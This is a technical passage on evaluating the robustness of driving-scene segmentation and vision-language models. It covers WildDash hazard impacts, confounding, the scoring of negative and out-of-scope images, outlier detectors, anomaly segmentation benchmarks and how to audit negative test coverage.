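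The images, the networks and the performance measure all changed between the first version of WildDash and WildDash 2, so it is hard to say why the hazards' impacts differ. For the hood, one reason may be that WildDash 2 has a class for the recording vehicle, which the first version lacked. Hazards can also affect systems very differently even when their overall scores are nearly equal. Particles lowered the performance of the leading panoptic entry on the leaderboard by 22% and that of the second-placed entry by 42%. A team therefore can't use impacts measured on another system to decide which hazards matter for its own.

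### Hazards that occur together

In the 2018 presentation on WildDash, Murschitz describes the impact scores as a way to trace bad results back to their actual reasons. The scores can suggest where to look, but hazards often occur together. At night, for example, a camera needs longer exposures, so images are also more likely to be blurred. The effect of darkness can then show up in the score for blur, a problem statisticians call confounding.

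In the following invented dataset, darkness lowers the score from 45 to 30 and blur has no effect at all:

| | Sharp images | Blurred images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 270 | 30 | 45 |
| Night | 40 | 60 | 30 |

The blurred images score 19% lower on average than the sharp ones (35 versus 43.1), but comparing the two groups separately by day and by night would show that blur makes no difference to the score. With this many images, a significance test would probably confirm the overall difference, though it can't show that blur is the reason.

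The 2018 WildDash results contain a likely case of this. The mIoU was 19.6 in tunnels, compared with 31.3 in cities and 32.7 off-road. Zendel and colleagues attribute the low tunnel score to low light, large areas of uniform texture and the rarity of tunnels in the training data. If many of the severely underexposed images show tunnels, some of the impact of underexposure comes from blank walls and unfamiliar scenes. They also suggest that the score at roundabouts, 36.6, may be high partly because slower vehicles cause less motion blur.

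Matching reduces the problem. For each dark and blurred image, the team looks for a dark but sharp one from a similar road, and compares only these pairs. The best pairs show the same scene with and without the hazard, as with the clean and muddy lens. Realistic artificial hazards can also provide such pairs.

If there are too few matches, the team can use regression, which estimates all the effects at once:

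score = baseline + a × dark + b × blur + c × glare + … + error.

Each hazard variable is 1 if the image shows the hazard and 0 if not. The coefficient b is the average change in score when blur is present and the other listed conditions stay the same. In the invented dataset, a regression with darkness and blur would give −15 for darkness and 0 for blur. The team can add variables for country, camera and type of road. If it suspects that two hazards together are worse than the sum of their separate effects, it can also add a product such as dark × blur.

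Modelling the ten WildDash clusters at two severity levels each takes 20 coefficients, plus one for the baseline. The WildDash 2 benchmark has 632 images within the specification, or about 30 per coefficient, which may be enough for the common hazards. The first WildDash benchmark had 141, or about seven per coefficient, which is too few. The model cannot separate the effects of two hazards that always occur together. If every night image is also blurred, for example, the team has to find some sharp night images.

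Regression also can't correct for conditions that nobody recorded, such as the type of camera.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The impacts above come from networks designed before 2023. *ObsDriveBench* provides results by weather for more recent models, but for vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions rather than for segmentation networks. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether an object is fully, partly or not observable to a camera, laser scanner or radar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

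| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| ObsDrive, trained in normal weather | 65.4 | 60.4 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
| ObsDrive, then trained in bad weather | 68.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 65.8 |

According to the paper's text, most models do best in normal weather, but its figures contradict this. GPT-5 did best in sleet and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fog. Of the 11 models not trained by the benchmark's makers, only four did best in normal weather. One of those four has the same five weather scores as another model, and these scores are far below its scores by sensor, so they are probably a copying error.

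This doesn't mean that sleet improves GPT-5's perception, because the questions are about different scenes in each kind of weather and may not be equally hard. If a sensor can detect almost nothing in heavy sleet, "not observable" will often be the right answer and an easy one to guess. A comparison by weather needs questions of similar difficulty as well as similar scenes.

The two ObsDrive rows are more informative because they show the same model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at two stages of training. After training on normal weather alone, its accuracy was 41% lower in sleet and 43% lower in snow than in normal weather. After further training on fog, rain, sleet and snow, the gaps shrank to 2% and 7%. As on WildDash 2, the effect of a hazard depended heavily on whether the model had trained on it. But the training and test images come from different recordings in the same dataset, so the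 improvement may be smaller with other cameras and roads.

*ObsDriveBench* also reports a test on DriveBench, which adds artificial darkness and weather to driving images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 42.8% of the perception questions correctly on clean images, 41.9% in snow, 41.5% in fog, 40.1% in rain and 36.2% in the dark. In relative terms, darkness lowered its score by 15%, and the three kinds of weather lowered it by between 2% and 6%. On questions about what would happen next, its accuracy was higher in snow (37.2%) than on clean images (35.4%).

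Small losses like these don't necessarily mean that the model sees well in bad weather. A model can answer some multiple-choice questions from the wording alone, and those answers stay correct however bad the image is. A team can measure this effect by asking the same questions with a blank image. If a model scores 43% on clean images, 40% on rainy ones and 35% on blank ones, then seeing the clean images adds eight points, and rain removes three of them. That is a loss of 38%, compared with 7% when calculated from the raw scores.

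## Images on which the system should decline to answer

When a loose cable produces a frame of pure noise, the frame has no correct answer, and any road the system reports has no basis in the image. The system should mark its output as invalid so that the car can warn the driver or slow down. Fog is a different case because it makes a street harder to interpret but still leaves a correct answer.

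Software testers try a program on ordinary input (positive tests), on input at the limits of what it should accept (border tests) and on input it should reject (negative tests). For a form that asks for someone's age, these might be 35, 110 and "blue". The program passes the negative test by showing an error message. For a driving system, the equivalents might be images of a clear street, the same street in dense fog, and an aquarium.

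In 2017, Zendel and colleagues argued that datasets need positive, borderline and negative test cases, which they called the Good, the Bad and the Ugly. Negative cases are those on which the system should decline to answer. They made up half of the 32 test cases that the paper listed as missing from stereo datasets. In 2018, Zendel and colleagues reviewed segmentation benchmarks and found no sign that any of them evaluated negative cases.

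### Why guessing pays on ordinary benchmarks

In Cityscapes and similar benchmarks, annotators mark anything outside the list of classes as unknown, and the scoring software skips those pixels. A system therefore gets the same score whether it labels a fallen tree as road or marks it as invalid. An image that contains only unknown things doesn't affect the score.

On all other pixels, "invalid" counts as a miss, while a guess may be right. Zendel and colleagues (2022) conclude that cautious systems are normally at a disadvantage to those that always guess.

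The advantage has a limit, because a wrong guess also lowers the IoU of the class the system guessed. Suppose that class has an IoU of J and a union of U pixels. Compared with answering "invalid", a correct guess raises the IoU by 1/U, and a wrong one lowers it by about J/U. If the guess is right with probability p, it pays when

p > J / (1 + J).

For a class with an IoU of 0.7, a guess can raise the score if it has more than a 41% chance of being right, even if it is more likely to be wrong. Such a guess may be harmless for a patch of grass, but not for a shape on the road that could be a pedestrian.

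### The negative images of WildDash

The 15 negative images of the first WildDash benchmark form three groups of five:

| Altered valid scenes | Noise and abstract images | Out-of-scope images |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue channels switched | Close-up of a white wall | Only sky with clouds |
| Black-and-white image | Noise from digital reception | Close-up of an anthill |
| Upside-down image | Noise from analogue reception | Indoor group photo |
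| Inverted colours | Black image with an error text | Aquarium |
| Image cut up and rearranged | Sensor noise in the dark | Road scene built from toys |

The 144 negative images of WildDash 2 include views from drones, abstract paintings of driving scenes, large image errors and an indoor volleyball match.

Many of these images still contain things a system could label correctly, such as the road and sky in the upside-down street image or the people in the group photo. Accepting only "invalid" as the right answer would penalise a system for recognising the upside-down road, but accepting only the real labels would again reward guessing.

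### The 2018 rule

For semantic segmentation, WildDash counts a pixel in a negative image as correct if the system marks it as invalid or gives it the label it has in a best-effort ground truth. For the upside-down image, the best-effort ground truth is the normal ground truth turned upside down. For the black-and-white image, it is the set of labels for the same scene in colour. The rule applies to each pixel separately, so a system can label part of an image and decline to label the rest.

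Here is an invented example with an upside-down street of 100 pixels:

| True content | Pixels | Correct label | Marked invalid | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 40 | 15 | 15 | 10 (as sky) |
| Sky | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 (as road) |
| Building | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The system gets 82 pixels right. It would get 29 right if "invalid" were the only correct answer, and 53 if only the real labels counted.

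*Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* explains that the scoring software counts both kinds of correct pixel as true positives when it calculates the IoU. The road has 30 true positives, and its union is its own 40 pixels plus the eight sky pixels labelled as road, so its IoU is 30/48, or 0.63. The sky's IoU is 32/50, or 0.64, and the building's is 1. The mean IoU is 0.76, but it would be 0.46 if "invalid" counted as wrong.

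Under the rule, a program that marks every pixel of every image as invalid should get full marks on the negative images, but it would score zero on all the others, where WildDash counts "invalid" as an error. Negative images make up 18.6% of the combined score, so the program would score about 18.6% overall. This is lower than any entry that *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* lists for WildDash 2, the weakest of which scores 32.2%. A team may use software that detects negative images from their content, but picking them out by hand or by file name counts as cheating.

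### The 2022 rule for panoptic segmentation

Panoptic segmentation needs a different rule because the system also has to outline individual objects. If the software filled in half of an object from the ground truth and took the other half from the system, the resulting outline would belong to neither. The 2022 paper describes the following procedure:

1. The benchmark's makers define a best-effort ground truth for each negative image. In the volleyball match, this might include the players.
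2. The scoring software looks for predicted segments that match a countable object in this ground truth, with the same class and an IoU above 0.5. It keeps them as correct.
3. It sets any other predicted segments that overlap the object to invalid.
4. Where the system itself marked pixels as invalid, the software replaces them with the best-effort ground truth, which raises the score.

Suppose a system outlines one player correctly, adds a stray "rider" segment over the same player, marks the floor as invalid and reports a car where there is only a bench. The player counts as correct, the software discards the stray segment, and there is no penalty for marking the floor as invalid. The car counts as a false object, because in negative images the benchmark also evaluates areas that have no label.

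In plain instance segmentation, a system can decline a negative image only as a whole, by reporting no objects in it. The best-effort ground truth is then used as its result.

### Early results

The three models that Zendel and colleagues tested in 2018 had the following mIoU scores:

| Training images | Images within the specification | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15.4 | 7.2 |
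| Mapillary Vistas, a similar number | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary Vistas, all public images | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Training on all the Mapillary images barely raised the ordinary score but more than doubled the score on negative images. There were only 15 negative images, so a few of them could account for most of that increase. Zendel and colleagues trained the models only on the classes that WildDash evaluates, so the models probably could not output "invalid" and scored points by assigning real labels instead.

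The model trained on all the Mapillary images confused road and sky at the top of upside-down images, because it had partly learned where each normally appears. Its confidence was much lower on altered and out-of-scope images than on ordinary ones, so Zendel and colleagues suggested suppressing its output when its confidence was low.

The two panoptic models from 2022 also did much worse on negative images. The one trained on Mapillary alone had a PQ of 17.1% on them, compared with 37.6% overall. The one trained further on WildDash 2 had 21.1%, compared with 42.2%. The further training on difficult street scenes raised the negative and overall scores by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same.

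### Confidence thresholds and outlier detectors

The simplest way to add an "invalid" answer is a confidence threshold. A segmentation network calculates a probability for every class at each pixel, and the team marks the pixel as invalid if the highest probability is below the threshold. WildDash's advice to entrants describes this as a quick and dirty hack.

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, found that a network's uncertainty was a poor way to detect negative images, those on which the system should decline to answer. They ranked all pixels in the WildDash benchmark by the network's uncertainty and checked whether those from the 15 negative images came first. They measured this with average precision (AP), the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A random ranking would get about 10%, because 15 of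 the 156 images are negative. The uncertainty ranking got 12% for a network trained on Cityscapes and 19% when the training also included the WildDash validation images.

The main reason is that networks also have low confidence on parts of almost every street image, such as the edges between objects, small objects and distant areas. If the confidence threshold is low enough to accept these parts, the system also accepts much of an image of an aquarium.

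Bevandić and colleagues did better with a separate outlier detector, a network trained to distinguish driving images from a large collection of general photographs. With Mapillary Vistas as the driving images, it reached an AP of 67%, or 89% without the five altered scenes, which it mostly classified as normal. They argue that these five can't be clearly distinguished from ordinary driving images, and report results with and without them.

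The same detector was useless when its only driving images in training came from Cityscapes. It treated all the WildDash images and 94% of the pixels in Mapillary Vistas as outliers. A team that tested it only on negative images would have given it a perfect score.

A year later, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, built outlier detection into the segmentation network. One of their two entries has a second output that estimates how likely each pixel is to be an outlier and overrides the class label when that probability is high. The other learns to spread probability evenly over all classes for unfamiliar content. The two entries scored 54.3% and 52.8% on the negative images, while the six other published entries scored between 15.7% and 43.6%.

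Outlier training reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. On the WildDash validation images, a comparable network without it had an mIoU of 49.1%, compared with 47.4% for the version with a second output and 46.7% for the one that spreads its probability.

On WildDash 2, a better segmentation model did not always get a better negative score. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* lists nine entries with negative scores from 20.4% to 40.8%. (These can't be compared with the 2019 scores, which come from the original 15 images.) The paper's own newest model had the best score on ordinary images, 51.6%, but only 29.0% on negative ones. After looking at example results, the researchers attributed this to the model finding more driving-related content in negative images than its competitors do.

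The same model can also decline in an unusual way. Its classes include many from other datasets, such as tables, books and boats, and the team changes these labels to "invalid" when it converts the model's output to the WildDash classes. This only works for objects that belong to one of the model's classes.

The model's scores also show that the benchmark only weakly penalizes declining too often. If the team added a detector that caught every negative image, the negative score would rise by 71 points, adding about 13 points (0.186 × 71) to the combined score. Ordinary images contribute 42 points (0.814 × 51.6). The combined score would therefore not fall below its original level until the detector wrongly rejected almost a third of ordinary images (13/42), an error rate that would make a camera system of little use in a car.

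### Unknown objects in normal scenes

When an image is wholly out of scope, the system should withhold all output for it. Most recent work addresses a different problem, in which an ordinary road scene contains one unfamiliar object, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. In that case the system should mark the sofa as unknown and still label the road and cars around it, so that the vehicle can steer past.

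WildDash doesn't measure the first ability. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, left it out of their survey for this reason, since it classifies entire scenes. They describe two benchmarks that do measure it:

- Fishyscapes includes 275 test images with real objects on roads and car parks, and 1,000 Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects such as cows, boats and sofas.
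- SegmentMeIfYouCan has 100 test images from the web, with anomalies such as elephants, pianos and tents, and 327 images of obstacles placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland.

Performance at recognizing unrelated images is a poor guide to performance at finding unexpected objects within a street scene. The 2019 network with a second output reached an average precision (AP) of 99% at separating WildDash streets from photographs of other scenes, but only 47% at finding animals pasted into the streets. Part of the gap arises because the animals cover far fewer pixels, so a random ranking would get about 50% on the first test and only a few percent on the second.

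Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan are now high. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% on the web images, without retraining the segmentation network. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the method wrongly flags 2.9% of the normal ones. In a 1280 by 720 image, that is about 22,000 normal pixels, the area of a square 148 pixels wide.

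Plain confidence measures still do badly. According to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), they and similar simple methods have F1 scores below 15% on the web images and below 12% on the obstacles. (The F1 score here counts whole objects rather than pixels.)

The web images of SegmentMeIfYouCan all show daytime scenes in clear weather, and anomalies cover about 14% of their area, which makes them fairly easy to find. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), tested leading methods on crowded Indian roads, where anomalies such as tyres, animals and piles of sand cover about 2%. The table shows the results for RbA, a method that flags regions that fit no known class, in a version that also learned from examples of outliers:

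| Training images | Test images | AP | Normal pixels flagged when 95% of anomalous pixels are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | Similar images, day | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Indian roads | Similar images, low light or bad weather | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Indian roads | Dashcam video | 37.7% | 29.4% |
| Cityscapes | Indian roads | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| Cityscapes | Dashcam video | 24.6% | 91.6% |

Darkness, rain and fog raise the share of false flags from 3.4% to 74.4% but hardly change the average precision (AP), so a team that reported only AP would miss the effect. False flags increase because the last few anomalous pixels become so hard to find that the system has to flag most of the image to catch them.

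Laskar and colleagues also measured how the false flags affect ordinary segmentation. For RbA trained on Cityscapes and tested on the still images from India, mIoU for known classes was 57.5% with the detector ignored and 11.9% with the detector set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. Newer methods may do better, but a team should test its outlier detector under the same visual hazards as the rest of the system.

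### Checking negative coverage

An auditor can treat negative cases as a second checklist, with its own coverage score. It should include faults that happen to real cameras and places where a real car can end up:

| Kind of case | Examples | How to get images |
|---|---|---|
| Signal faults | Black frame, noise, swapped colours, scrambled image | Alter existing images with software |
| Blocked or damaged optics | Lens covered with mud or snow, cracked glass | Stage them with a parked car |
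| Wrong camera position | Upside-down image, view of only sky or ground | Move the camera |
| Places outside the specification | Car wash, ferry deck, the back of a car transporter | Record them |
| Unrelated scenes | Aquarium, anthill, paintings | Use existing photographs |

Unrelated scenes, such as an anthill, are the least urgent because cars will rarely film them. They are still an easy way to check that the system can decline kinds of images that nobody thought of during its development. Unknown objects in normal scenes need a separate list, with ground truth for the object and for everything around it.

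A system that passes on all five noise images in the first WildDash could still fail on as many as 45% of such images, by the usual 95% bound. Some faults can't be seen in a single image. A frozen camera, for example, keeps sending a normal picture of a street the car has already left, so testing for this fault requires a sequence of images.

A lens with a few specks of mud is a border case and a completely covered one is a negative case, so the team should record images at several levels of severity in between and note where the system starts to decline. The team should publish the share of border cases the system declined next to the share of negative cases it declined, because a system that always declines gets a perfect score on the negative cases.

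A benchmark's makers decide where its specification ends, and Zendel and colleagues admit that the line is ambiguous. They classed the black-and-white image as a negative case because their task is defined for colour images, but it would be an ordinary input for a system with a greyscale camera. For a product, the decision belongs to the manufacturer, which sets the ODD and is accountable for it.

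The auditor should check that the manufacturer fixed this line before the tests, as with the domain statement behind the checklist, because moving it later can turn failures into passes. Suppose a system declines to answer in 40 of 50 images of dense fog. If dense fog is a border case, the system has failed at least 40 tests. If the manufacturer moves dense fog outside the specification after seeing the results, those 40 responses become passes, though drivers will meet just as much fog as before.
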